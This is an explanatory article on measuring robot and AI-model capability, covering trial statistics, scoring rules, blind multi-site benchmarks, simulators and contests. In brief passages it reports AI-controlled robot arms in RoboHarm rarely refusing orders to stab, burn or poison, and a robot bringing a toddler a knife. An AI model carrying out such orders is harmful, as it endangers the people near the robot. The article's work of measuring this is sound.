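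### The makers' defence

Makers can reply that they never meant a demo to be a measurement. Elluswamy testified that Tesla wanted "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016. Google told the BBC that it made the Gemini video to show the range of the model's abilities and inspire developers. New abilities usually appear as rare successes long before they become reliable, and a company that waited for a 99% success rate would have nothing to show for years.

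This is a fair defence of a film presented only as showing what is possible. It fails for Tesla's film because the caption said, in the present tense, that the car was driving itself, and Musk repeated the claim publicly. Figure included a better caveat with its results from the 30 homes: "The point is not that general humanoid robotics is solved."

Levine's company builds models for robots, so he benefits from good publicity for them, but he told Ars Technica that there is always a gap between a demo and a robot's real capability. He would measure capability with large quantitative evaluations in real environments. Those evaluations are expensive, and most viewers will continue to see videos instead.

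### Questions for a viewer

A bad answer to one of the earlier questions makes the later ones much less important.

1. Who first published the footage? If it was neither the maker nor someone who was there, the robot may not exist.
2. Who or what controlled the robot, and what information did it get that viewers can't see?
3. How many attempts did the crew film, and how many succeeded?
4. Is the video a single take at normal speed, with the pauses left in?
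5. Who chose the room and the objects, and had the robot practised with them?
6. Did anyone touch the robot or move an object, on or off camera?
7. If the maker gives a success rate, what counted as a failure?

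## How many trials a claim needs and how to score them

Viewers learn more from a maker's published record of successes and failures than from any selected clip. But with few trials, luck can push the success rate far from the robot's usual performance. Two testers who watch the same trials can also report very different success rates if they score them by different rules.

### What 19 successes in 20 trials show

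RoboCurve is a start-up that tests AI models on real robots. On its page on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, RoboCurve argues that models that look strong in simulation can do much worse in the real world. In September 2026, it had GPT-6 Astra control two robot arms to put a red block into a bowl. Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 trials.

The robot's true success rate, *p*, is the share of trials it would pass if testers ran them indefinitely under the same conditions. It may well differ from 95%. A robot with a true rate of 85% would get at least 19 successes in 20 trials about 18% of the time.

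An exact 95% confidence interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.751

Its upper end is the rate at which 19 or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − *p*²⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.999

The interval therefore runs from about 75% to 99.9%, so the robot might fail with as many as one block in four or as few as about one in 800. A factory owner would regard robots at these two extremes as different products, and 20 trials are too few to distinguish them.

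Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many trials. With 95 successes in 100 trials, it runs from about 89% to 98%, and with 190 in 200, from about 91% to 98%. The interval accounts only for chance variation under the test conditions, so it doesn't cover what would happen with a glass marble or a smaller bowl.

### Showing that failures are rare

Suppose a maker wants to claim that its robot fails less than 1% of the time. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the maker needs enough flawless trials that a robot with a 1% failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

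0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ 299

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/*n*. Twenty trials without a failure therefore support only a failure rate below about 15%, and showing the 99.9% reliability that Rodney Brooks discusses would take about 3,000. Supporting a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 trials if none fail and about 470 if one does. Testers who see a failure in trial 200 can't discard the first 200 trials and restart the count.

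Running 300 trials is practical for a short task. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) estimates from RoboCurve's tests that each attempt with the block took Astra 2.5 minutes and cost $0.94. At that rate, 300 attempts would take 12.5 hours and cost about $280, not counting the time of the person who puts the block back. On the real Unitree humanoid, where one trial with Astra took more than an hour, 300 would take weeks of full-time work.

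As robots improve, they fail less often, so testers have to wait longer to see each failure. Paxton (2026) quotes Jason Ma of the robotics company Dyna as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck" once models do fairly well.

### Comparing two systems

Comparing two systems usually takes more trials than estimating the performance of one, because luck affects both results. The table shows roughly how many trials each system needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual test with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

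| True success rates | Trials per system |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 |

Twenty trials are plenty when the difference is very large. Astra succeeded with the block in 19 of 20 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded in one. On a harder task, inserting a round puzzle piece into its slot, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each succeeded in 2 of 20. The 95% confidence interval for that result runs from about 1% to 32%, so one model could easily be several times as good as the other despite their equal scores.

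Confidence intervals also can't correct for an unfair comparison. According to Blanco, RoboCurve ran Astra two days after the other models, and the person who graded the trials knew which model was in control. In two days, somebody may bump a camera or a gripper may loosen. A grader who knows which model is running may also score a favourite more leniently. Neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of 18 successes with the block, but either could decide a comparison between 12 successes and 15.

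### Why 100 trials may not count as 100

In the humanoid simulation run by Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. If all the trials were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by luck, would be

√(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.43 × 0.57/100) ≈ 0.07

The 95% interval for Astra's 18-point lead would then run from about 4 to 32 points. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time. GPT-6.2 Sol, with 41 successes, would be indistinguishable from Fable.

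However, the 100 trials consist of ten tasks with ten scenes each. Astra passed all 40 trials of four tasks, none of the laundry trials, and 21 of the 50 trials of the other five tasks. Someone who knows the task can therefore predict many of the results, and an eleventh trial of the piano task would add almost no information about housework in general.

The size of this effect follows from the same numbers. Even if those 21 successes were spread evenly over the five tasks, Astra's success rates on the ten tasks would have a standard deviation of about 36 points. Dividing by √10 gives a standard error of about 11 points for its average, compared with 5 points for 100 independent trials. For a claim about household and industrial tasks in general, the 100 trials are therefore worth at most about 18 independent ones. (Even this is generous, because Artificial Analysis chose the ten tasks and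 didn't draw them at random from all the work a humanoid might do.)

Both models attempted the same ten tasks, so the uncertainty in the comparison depends on how evenly Astra's lead is spread across them. The two tied on navigation and laundry. If Astra led by two or three successes on each of the other eight tasks, the interval for its lead on similar tasks would run from about 11 to 25 points, which is convincing. But if the whole lead came from two tasks, with nine more successes on each, the interval would run from about −9 to 45 points, and Fable might be the better model on a different set of ten tasks.

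None of this matters for a claim about only these ten tasks. Ten scenes per task are a reasonable sample for that claim, except that all ten scored trials of a task started from the same notes and code, which the model had saved during practice. A mistake or a lucky discovery in the notes could decide the outcome of all ten trials. To measure how much the results depend on the notes, testers would have to repeat the practice as well as the trials.

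The number of models matters too. Nine models make 36 possible pairs. If all nine were equally good and testers accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm for each pair, they should expect one or two false alarms. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for each pair to about 0.14%. The gap between 61 and 43 would not meet that threshold even if all the trials were independent. The correction is strict, and testers who had planned only this one comparison wouldn't need it, but testers who chose the top two after seeing the results would need to account for the other pairs.

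Results were even more unevenly distributed in RoboHarm, another RoboCurve test. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three policies controlling real arms received five dangerous orders across 300 trials. They explicitly refused in 22 trials (7%), and 20 of those refusals came from one model refusing one task. An interval calculated as if the 300 trials were independent would run from about 5% to 11%, but no policy refused every kind of order at about that rate.

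### Toyota's blind trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025) shows what a careful comparison involves. The team, at the Toyota Research Institute, tested whether a robot policy learns a task better if it has first practised many others. It trained large behavior models, which are policies that learn many tasks at once, on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. It then trained some of them further on a single task and compared them with policies trained from scratch on that task alone.

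On real robots, the procedure had these steps:

1. The team fixed a starting arrangement of the objects.
2. Every policy attempted that arrangement once, in random order. The team called this group of trials a bundle.
3. Before each attempt, the evaluator put the objects back, using a picture of the desired scene laid over the live camera image.
4. The evaluator answered yes-or-no questions about the attempt, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple, without knowing which policy was in control.
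5. After the bundle, the evaluator moved on to a new arrangement.

Running the policies in random order within each bundle deals with the problem of RoboCurve's two-day gap. If the light fades during the afternoon, the change affects all the policies. Blinding prevents the evaluator from favouring one policy when scoring, or by putting the objects back more carefully for it.

Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition on real robots, for a total of 1,800, and usually 200 in simulation. The broadly trained model did better overall than the specialists, both in simulation and on real robots. Its advantage was clearest when the team changed the test conditions. On 16 simulated tasks from its training, it was measurably better than the specialist on three under normal conditions and on ten under changed ones. It also learned a long new task, setting a breakfast table, from 15% of the demonstrations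 and outperformed a specialist trained on all of them.

Even 200 trials per policy leave many comparisons undecided, and 50 leave more. If one policy's true success rate were 60% and another's 50%, an ordinary significance test with 50 trials each would detect the difference only about one time in six. So two policies that the study couldn't distinguish on some task may still differ by an amount a user would notice. The team tried to choose tasks with success rates near 50%, because two policies are hard to rank when both almost always succeed or both almost always fail.

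The team also checked its scoring by having people who hadn't run the trials review about 27% of nearly 2,700 real attempts, including some from earlier rounds. In 2.3% of cases, the reviewers disagreed with the original record about whether the attempt succeeded, and they disagreed with 6.25% of the answers overall. An error of 2.3% hardly matters when policies succeed half the time, but it would make a claimed failure rate below 1% meaningless, no matter how many trials were run.

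Large samples don't remove every source of doubt. The team tested only one trained copy of each policy, so its intervals don't account for random variation between training runs. After completing the evaluations, the team also found an error in how it had prepared the training data. That error may have lowered the broadly trained model's performance when it had no further training on the task.

### Stopping early without cheating

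Running 50 trials per policy is wasteful if one policy is obviously better after 15, but a tester who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look significant will get too many false alarms. If two policies are equally good, checking once at the end gives a 5% chance of a false alarm, while checking five times at equal intervals, each at the usual 5% level, raises the chance to about 14%. The same problem arises when a test ends without a clear winner and the tester adds ten more trials. Statisticians call such practices p-hacking, though people often do them in good faith.

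The simplest remedy is to plan the checks in advance and divide the permitted risk among them. With five checks, a threshold of 1% for each keeps the total risk at or below 5%. However, this makes a real difference harder to detect.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a more efficient procedure called STEP. Testers first choose the maximum number of trials and the acceptable risk of wrongly declaring the new policy better. They then run each policy once and record how many successes each has had so far. For every possible pair of success counts at every stage, STEP specifies whether to stop and declare a winner or run each policy again. These rules keep the total risk of a false declaration, added up over all the stages, within the chosen limit whatever the policies' true success rates are. If neither policy is clearly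 ahead when the trials run out, STEP declares no winner.

STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated trials. The savings were largest when the policies being compared performed similarly, which is when the most trials are needed. Snyder and colleagues note that robot studies typically run only 10 to 60 trials per setting because people have to reset the scene and large policies are slow.

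The method handles only success or failure, not partial credit, and it assumes that testers draw each starting scene independently from the same range of scenes. A test that stops early also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead, because it is more likely to stop during a lucky streak. Early stopping is therefore better for choosing between two policies than for reporting a success rate. The Toyota team used an earlier sequential test for success-or-failure results and an ordinary comparison of averages for partial-credit scores.

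### What to report besides the success rate

A year before the Toyota study, *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) criticised the field for relying on success rates alone. It recommended that researchers also report the exact experimental conditions, use several other measures, analyse the results statistically and describe how the robot failed.

Describing how a robot failed can be more useful than measuring its success rate more precisely. In one of the Toyota team's simulated tasks, turning a cup upside down, the broadly trained model succeeded in only 33.5% of 200 trials after its further training. In 89 of those trials, the robot never moved from its starting position. An engineer would look for a different fault in a robot that freezes than in one that drops the cup.

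The Toyota study followed all four recommendations, as expected, since most of the people who wrote the 2024 paper worked at the same institute. A later study with links to the institute, *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), thanks five people for quality assurance of its evaluations, and two of them, Phoebe Horgan and Gordon Richardson, helped write the 2024 recommendations. The two studies are evidence of a habit at one institute rather than in the whole field.

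Adoption elsewhere has been partial. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real-robot version of its benchmark, with 18 tasks on three kinds of robot. This version standardises the equipment, lighting and scene resets, which makes the conditions much easier to report and repeat. RoboCurve's September comparison had neither a blind grader nor interleaved trials, although the recommendations were two years old and Toyota had shown a year earlier that both were feasible.

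### Deciding what counts as success

Testers should define success before the first trial, because the number of trials means little without a definition. If they wait, they will have to decide whether a plate leaning against the rack is "in" the dishwasher when they already know which answer would help their robot.

Good criteria are specific enough that two strangers would agree on the result. In the pour-over coffee task from Artificial Analysis, at least 150 ml of water has to pass through the dripper, with at most 5% spilled. In the plant-watering task, the robot has to give every pot at least 60 ml but may spill up to 20%. A robot that spills 10% would therefore fail the coffee task but could pass the watering task. Several criteria also require the robot's hands to be open or away from the object, so a dish that would fall as soon as the robot let go doesn't count.

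Partial credit gives points for completing some steps of a task. When nearly every trial fails, how far the robot got through the task is the only useful information. The Toyota team divided each real-robot task into milestones and scored the share that the robot reached. By this measure, the models with broad training did measurably better than the specialists on four of five complex new tasks, compared with two of five by success rate.

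Partial credit can also make a failing robot look competent. RoboCurve's puzzle task is a good example, because the models usually got stuck at the last step. Suppose that task had four equal milestones (find the piece, grip it, carry it to the slot, insert it) and that all 18 failed trials reached the third. A model with 2 successes in 20 would then score

(2 + 18 × 0.75) / 20 = 77.5%

Nobody who wanted finished puzzles would call that robot 77.5% successful.

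In the humanoid simulation, partial credit raised Astra's score from 61 to 71.0 and Fable 5.2's from 43 to 57.5, so Astra's lead shrank from 18 points to 13.5. Both models averaged about 25 points out of 100 on failed trials, so Fable gained more because it failed more often.

RoboCurve has also reported a result of 97% over 120 trials, in which 20 trials of putting the cap on a pen had a success rate of only 60%. These figures can't all come from counting every trial equally as a pass or a failure. Sixty percent of 20 is 12 successes, so even if the other 100 trials all succeeded, the total would be

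(100 + 12) / 120 = 93.3%

Partial credit or unequal task weights could explain the difference. With partial credit, the eight failed pen trials would need to average 0.55 points each to bring the total to 97%, assuming every other trial was perfect. Either way, a buyer would be wrong to read 97% as three failures in 100 attempts, and would learn more from the 60% success rate on the pen task. Even that figure is uncertain, because 12 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate from 36% to 81%.

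### Time limits, retries and aborted trials

A time limit can turn a slow success into a failure. In the Toyota study, policies turned a mug upright more often on a real robot than in simulation, although simulation is usually easier. The simulator stopped every trial after a fixed time, while the person running the real trials decided when to stop. When the team applied the simulator's limit to recordings of the real trials, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. Testers can avoid much of this problem by recording how long each success took, so that readers can apply whatever limit suits their purpose.

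Retries also need a scoring rule. A robot that caps a pen on 60% of attempts will succeed at least once in three tries about 94% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Picking up a dropped pen and trying again is a valuable skill, so a robot deserves credit for doing it within a single trial. If a person has to put the pen back, that trial is a failure and the next attempt is a new trial.

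Aborted trials are the easiest to leave out without intending to deceive. The 89 trials in which Toyota's simulated robot didn't move could have looked like technical faults. Leaving them out would have raised the success rate for turning over the cup from 33.5% to about 60%. The team rightly counted them as failures, because a user would still need the cup turned over.

An invented set of 50 trials shows how far such choices can add up:

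| What happened (invented numbers) | Trials | Strict rule | Generous rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within the time limit | 30 | Success | Success |
| Success after the time limit | 4 | Failure | Success |
| Success after a person put the object back | 5 | Failure | Success |
| Half the steps completed | 6 | Failure | Half a point |
| Network fault | 3 | Failure | Left out |
| Emergency stop | 2 | Failure | Left out |
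| **Score** | **50** | **60%** | **93%** |

Testers can reasonably repeat a trial that was stopped by a power cut. A network fault is harder to excuse when the robot's model runs in a distant data centre, because the customer's robot will depend on a network too. Someone who doesn't know which policy was controlling the robot should decide whether to repeat a trial, and the report should list every aborted trial with its cause.

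### Unsafe trials

Evaluators should count an emergency stop as a failure and also report it separately. They should also keep a separate count of trials in which the robot finishes the job dangerously. If a robot puts away a plate in each of 100 trials but hits someone in five of them, a 100% success rate is accurate but doesn't show that the robot is unsafe. Bhamidipaty and colleagues counted unsafe outcomes directly, such as bringing a toddler a knife. Averaging such outcomes with successes would let enough successes offset them.

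A low success rate doesn't make a robot safe. A robot that tries to carry out a dangerous order and drops the tool has failed at the task, but it hasn't refused. Popular AI therefore treats explicit refusals as a separate result in its account of RoboHarm.

Claims that accidents are rare need the most trials. Twenty trials without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to about 14%, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 accident-free trials.

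## How to design and run a credible robot test

Three thousand accident-free trials are weak evidence of safety at home if they all took place in one tidy laboratory where the developer's staff set out the cups. More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they can't correct for easy tasks, familiar rooms or helpful testers. Organisers have to deal with those problems when they design the test.

### Design choices and what they guard against

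Benchmark designers usually choose tasks that a robot can already do, at least under a person's control, because they need recordings of successful attempts for training. Such a test leaves out tasks that people need done but no robot can do yet. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* proposes starting from people's needs and wording each task as they would. The robot must then also judge whether it can do the task. A humanoid might fetch a step stool to change a ceiling bulb, whereas a robot on wheels should ask for help. The success check must also match the request. In one simulated task, the instruction is to put three condiments into a box, but the attempt fails unless the soy sauce and vinegar bottles stand upright, a requirement the instruction doesn't mention.

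Testing a policy in scenes held out of its training shows whether it works only in a familiar room. On 12 of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, Chen and colleagues ran half the trials in the standard scene and half with different backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. The policy with the best score in the standard scene fell from 22.0 out of 100 to 1.6 in the changed scenes, where no policy scored above 7.

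The choice of which conditions to change in a test also matters. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, used the RoboColiseum simulator to change one condition at a time. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 10 points out of 100 when the cameras were moved, but 77 when the images were degraded with noise, lost frames and blocked lenses. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 20 points with the same degraded images. A test that only moved the cameras would have missed Sol's main weakness.

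Developers should disclose what the robot practised, because practice can change its score and ranking. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study on real robots unrelated to the similarly named simulator, tested five specialised policies with and without practice. After training on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 84% of trials with a Franka arm. Without practice, on tasks that evaluators made up on the spot, it came last of the five with that arm, and no policy succeeded in more than 13% of attempts at any kind of task. The tasks differed, so practice doesn't explain the whole gap. But a buyer who saw only the 84% figure would badly overestimate how well the robot would handle a new chore.

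Keeping the clock running while the system thinks guards against plans that work only if the world pauses. It also makes limits on retries meaningful, because a limit on steps doesn't restrict how long a model thinks about each one, while limits on time and spending do. Organisers can publish the success rate at several limits instead of choosing one, as the team that tested Astra on 12 benchmarks did for every multiple of the standard limit from one to ten.

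Finally, the people who set out the objects should have no stake in the result. In *RoboChallenge*, Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025) had three groups of testers run the same policies on two tasks. Testers who had developed the models got the best results. They appeared to place the objects at random but gradually moved them towards "sweet spots" where the policy had succeeded before. Newcomers who had only read the instructions got the least stable results, because they sometimes hit a sweet spot by accident and didn't know how much to vary the positions. Testers who matched the scene to a reference photograph laid over the live camera image got the most stable results.

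### A prototype that asks for breakfast

The 12-benchmark team combined several of these choices in a simulated apartment. Conventional benchmarks define success as a list of facts that must be true at one moment. In BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of simulated household activities, bacon counts as cooked once its temperature has passed a threshold, even if it then burns or the robot leaves the stove on.

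In the team's example, a resident who has to leave in 15 minutes asks, "Could you make me breakfast?" Toast is worth 0.5, toast with egg 0.8, and toast with egg and coffee 1.0. Breakfast keeps its full value until minute 15 and then loses it steadily, reaching zero at minute 30. If the score is the product of the two, plain toast after 10 minutes earns 0.5, while the full breakfast after 25 minutes earns only

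1.0 × (30 − 25) / 15 ≈ 0.33

The team calls these numbers illustrative, but a scale of this kind gives credit for a sensible compromise, which a pass-or-fail check can't do.

The robot must also, without being told, close the refrigerator within a minute of opening it, turn off an empty burner within two minutes and dry a wet floor within five. Scoring continues for five minutes after the robot says it has finished. The robot gets no recordings of the task and has to work out how the toaster operates while being timed.

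The team had Astra control a two-armed mobile robot in this apartment. While tidying a desk, it moved a book but knocked other things onto the floor and pushed the monitor out of place with its elbow. While putting away groceries, it left the refrigerator open for nearly eight minutes because it had turned to carrying fruit. When it wanted bacon, it held the refrigerator door open with one arm but stood where the door blocked the other. It let go to reach inside, and the door swung shut. At an unfamiliar tap, it kept pushing a handle that it needed to turn until the sink overflowed. (The egg that charred while Astra was computing came from the same apartment.)

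Better grippers would have prevented few of these failures. Leaving the refrigerator open is a lapse of attention, and checking only at the end would not have caught it because the door was closed by then. The mistakes with the tap and the refrigerator door show poor understanding of how things move. But the team published only a handful of episodes and no success rates, so we can't tell how often Astra makes such mistakes.

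Turning the prototype into a benchmark raises further problems. If simulated time passes while a model computes, its score depends partly on how busy the company's servers are. The organisers could instead add a fixed amount of simulated time per token, which would be reproducible but wouldn't match a real robot's delays. Automatic scoring is unreliable. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, AI models that judge success from images reach at most 60% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so for now people have to do much of the judging.

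### Blind comparisons at many sites

A single apartment or laboratory, however well designed, is still one place. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the testing over seven universities that had the same type of robot arm. Each comparison works as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and hides their names from the evaluator.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, choosing both freely.
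3. Both policies attempt the task from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains why.

Software combines the choices into a ranking that accounts for task difficulty. In return for each comparison they run, evaluators can request one for their own policy.

The study covered 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and ranked all seven by their average progress. RoboArena's ranking matched this reference much better than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, RoboArena had an advantage because its comparisons used the same tasks as the reference, while the conventional test used different ones. The result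 is still a good reason to doubt that 17 tasks can rank policies meant for general use.

RoboColosseum applied the method on a much larger scale. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators instead of relying on students and volunteers. In 41 days, the operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. They compared eight systems, three of them language models, on four kinds of robot.

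The team used this large set of comparisons to measure how many a ranking needs. On average, about 1,100 randomly chosen comparisons put 90% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the full data, and about 4,800 put 95% in the same order. Concentrating on pairs whose order was still uncertain reached 90% with 400 to 500. The team also split the sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. The two rankings matched on about 85% of pairs for two of the robots, but on only 59% for a cheap arm called the SO-101. Guessing would give 50%. RoboArena's figure of 100 comparisons is therefore not a safe rule for other robots and systems.

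A ranking also doesn't show how good the winner is. MolmoAct2 ranked first among the specialised policies in all six task categories, yet it succeeded in only 6% to 13% of attempts. In 901 direct comparisons, language models got further than specialised policies 394 times and less far 265 times, with the rest tied. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better than the policies they were compared with, and Grok 4.7 did worse. Across all systems, the success rate fell from 30.7% on tasks evaluators rated easy to 0.4% on those they rated hardest. Evaluators submitted these ratings together with the results, so watching a robot fail may have made some tasks seem harder.

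Organisers may not be independent even when the evaluators are blinded. Several people worked on both RoboColosseum and MolmoAct2, and for two of the robots, the policies learned from data collected for MolmoAct2. Those data may have suited MolmoAct2 better than its rivals. An organiser without a policy of its own could have avoided this possible bias.

Atreya and colleagues list other weaknesses. Because evaluators choose their own tasks, it is hard to isolate the effect of one condition, such as the camera angle. Dishonest evaluators could submit false votes, and developers could tune their policies to please evaluators. Changing tasks also make it hard to track progress towards general ability. If evaluators set harder tasks as robots improve, the success rate could stay at 13% despite a large gain in ability.

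### Shared robots

RoboChallenge keeps its robots in one place and lets developers connect to them over the internet. The developers' models run on their own computers, receive images from the robot's cameras and send back movement commands. This makes it easy to take part, and every model is tested from the same starting scenes. There are ten robots of four types and 30 tabletop tasks, with ten attempts at each task. Developers can train on up to 1,000 recordings per task.

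The best early entry, which used a separate version of π0.5 for each task, succeeded in about 43% of attempts. A version trained on all the tasks for one robot type, with about 50 recordings per task, succeeded in about 18%. Different people trained the two versions, which may explain part of the gap, but it is still another reason to ask what a policy was trained on before the test.

RoboChallenge's organisers can't see what is controlling the robot from the other end of the connection. Yakefu and colleagues concede that a user could run a different model from the one named, or have a person control the robot, and they rely on users' honesty. Developers could also tune their policies to the fixed scenes, though the team hasn't observed this.

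RoboDojo's real-robot test addresses more of these problems. Three people score every trial without knowing which policy was running, and the organisers publish the videos and hear appeals. Academic institutions run the test without company money. Policies must also pass a check on hidden layouts, although the ranking uses public ones. For a verified result, developers have to release the trained model and its code. Others can then rerun the model, which makes it much harder to keep an operator hidden. But this rule excludes companies that keep their models private, so a test meant to include the leading language models needs inspectors instead of a release requirement.

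RoboDojo also has a teleoperated baseline. Expert operators succeeded in every trial of the 18 real tasks, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8%. The arms and grippers were therefore adequate, and nearly all of the gap came from the controllers. Each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice, so an ordinary person might do much worse. In RoboDojo's simulator, where the tasks were different, experts using virtual reality succeeded in only 76% of trials, so a perfect score there is evidently not a realistic standard even for people.

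### How far to trust a simulator

Zhang and colleagues used simulation for their main test of Astra partly because running dozens of specialised policies on the same real robot would have been impractical. But simulated results are useful only if they predict what real robots do.

Researchers check this by running several policies both ways. One common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when they have no linear relationship. Another is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are:

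MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|

Here *N* is the number of policies and *R*ᵢ is the real success rate of policy *i*. The maximum covers only the policies *j* that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to *i*, and it is zero if there are none.

Suppose that policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 60% and 55% of real trials. If a simulator swaps B and C in its ranking, the error is 5 points for each of them and zero for A, so the simulator's mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) is 10/3, or about 3.3 points. If it swaps A and B instead, the MMRV is 40/3, or about 13.3 points. The second swap is a worse mistake because A and B differ by 20 points in real trials.

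Both measures can be perfect even when every simulated success rate is wrong. If a simulator adds 15 points to each policy's success rate, the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. Researchers could safely use that simulator to choose the best policy, but a policy that scores 95% in simulation would succeed only 80% of the time on the real robot.

A few real trials can correct this kind of error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a method called SureSim, which is based on a statistical technique known as prediction-powered inference. Testers run a policy in many simulated scenes, pick some of the scenes at random and repeat those with a real robot. In its basic form, the estimate is

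average simulated result + average of (real − simulated) over the repeated scenes

Suppose a policy succeeds in 72% of 1,000 simulated scenes, and testers repeat 50 of those scenes on a real robot. The policy succeeds in 35 of the 50 in simulation and 30 in reality, and the only disagreements are five scenes where it succeeds in simulation but fails on the real robot. Its success rate in these scenes is 10 points lower in reality, so the corrected estimate is 62%, with a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. The 50 real trials alone would give 60%, with a margin of about 14 points. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate with real trials alone would take about 120 of them.

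The gain depends on how often simulation and reality agree scene by scene. If they agreed only by chance, the margin of error in this basic version would grow to about 19 points, which is wider than it would be without the simulator. The correction also applies only to the kind of scene that the testers repeated in reality, so fifty tabletop trials can't correct the results from a thousand simulated kitchens. So far, simulators have proved useful for short tabletop tasks, but not for long household jobs.

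### What contests measure

What a public contest measures depends heavily on what its rules allow people to do.

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which a US defence research agency started after the Fukushima nuclear accident, held its final in June 2015. Robots had an hour to complete eight tasks, including driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and one surprise task. People controlled the robots from out of sight, and the organisers degraded the connection once a robot was indoors. Detailed images arrived only in one-second bursts, up to 30 seconds apart. A second link worked all the time but carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte picture would take about 83 seconds to send.

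Operators could hardly steer every movement through such a link, so the robots had to carry out parts of each task by themselves. Three teams completed all eight tasks, and the winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took less than 45 minutes. Because skilled operators could make up for weak software, the contest measured how well people and a robot worked together over a bad connection, not how much the robot could do alone. Each team had two runs and kept the better one, which made the results look slightly more reliable than they were.

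Beijing's half-marathon for humanoids penalises remote control. At the second race, in April 2026, the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. A remotely controlled robot from the company Honor finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the penalty raised its time to almost 58 minutes. Another Honor robot, which navigated by itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds, won the race.

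Multiplying remotely controlled robots' times by 1.2 encouraged teams to automate, but the factor is arbitrary, and a remotely controlled robot that finished in 42 minutes would still have won. Separate rankings would have made autonomous and remotely controlled runs easier to compare. The race mainly tests legs, motors, batteries and cooling, and for the autonomous robots also the ability to follow a course known in advance. The first winner, in 2025, took 2 hours and 40 minutes, so the hardware and running software improved greatly in a year, but neither race required robots to judge unfamiliar objects.

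The World Humanoid Robot Games, also in Beijing, cover more abilities. The first Games, in August 2025, included races, football and kickboxing, as well as work such as sorting medicines and cleaning. The work events are closer to a test of general ability than any race. However, a medal from the 2026 Games is evidence of that ability only if the event's rules excluded remote control and rehearsal with the same objects. A contest also gives each robot too few attempts to estimate a success rate.

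### A protocol for the coffee test

The 2009 description of the coffee test sets out the task but not how to run it as a measurement. The following protocol would make the result hard to dispute.

Developers hand over a fixed version of the robot, the model and the harness before the organisers draw 100 homes at random from a large pool of volunteers, with quotas for kitchen size and type of coffee equipment. Nobody connected with the developer may see the homes beforehand, and the owners shouldn't tidy up. If the robot can't get through the front door, the attempt counts as a failure.

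Developers may practise in any other kitchen. They must disclose how many kitchens they used, how many hours of recordings they collected and whether anyone wrote routines for particular coffee machines. The robot may explore the test kitchen only during the timed test.

Each home hosts three attempts in random order. In one, the robot works alone. In another, a skilled operator controls the same robot and sees only through its cameras. In the third, an adult who has never been in the home makes the coffee by hand. Every attempt follows the same steps:

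1. Staff restore the kitchen to match photographs taken that morning.
2. The owner, who has privately written down how they like their coffee, opens the door and asks for a cup in their own words.
3. A 45-minute clock starts, and it doesn't stop for computation or network delays.
4. The robot or person may ask questions. The owner answers truthfully but doesn't point at or touch anything.
5. Retries are free within the time limit, but nobody resets anything. Any physical help from a bystander ends the attempt as a failure.
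6. The robot or person serves the coffee in another room, and cameras keep recording for ten minutes.

To confirm that the robot is acting autonomously, inspectors monitor its connection and the computers at the other end. Developers pay for their own computing, which is capped at, say, $20 per attempt. Without a cap, a company could raise its robot's success rate by spending more on computing than any household would pay.

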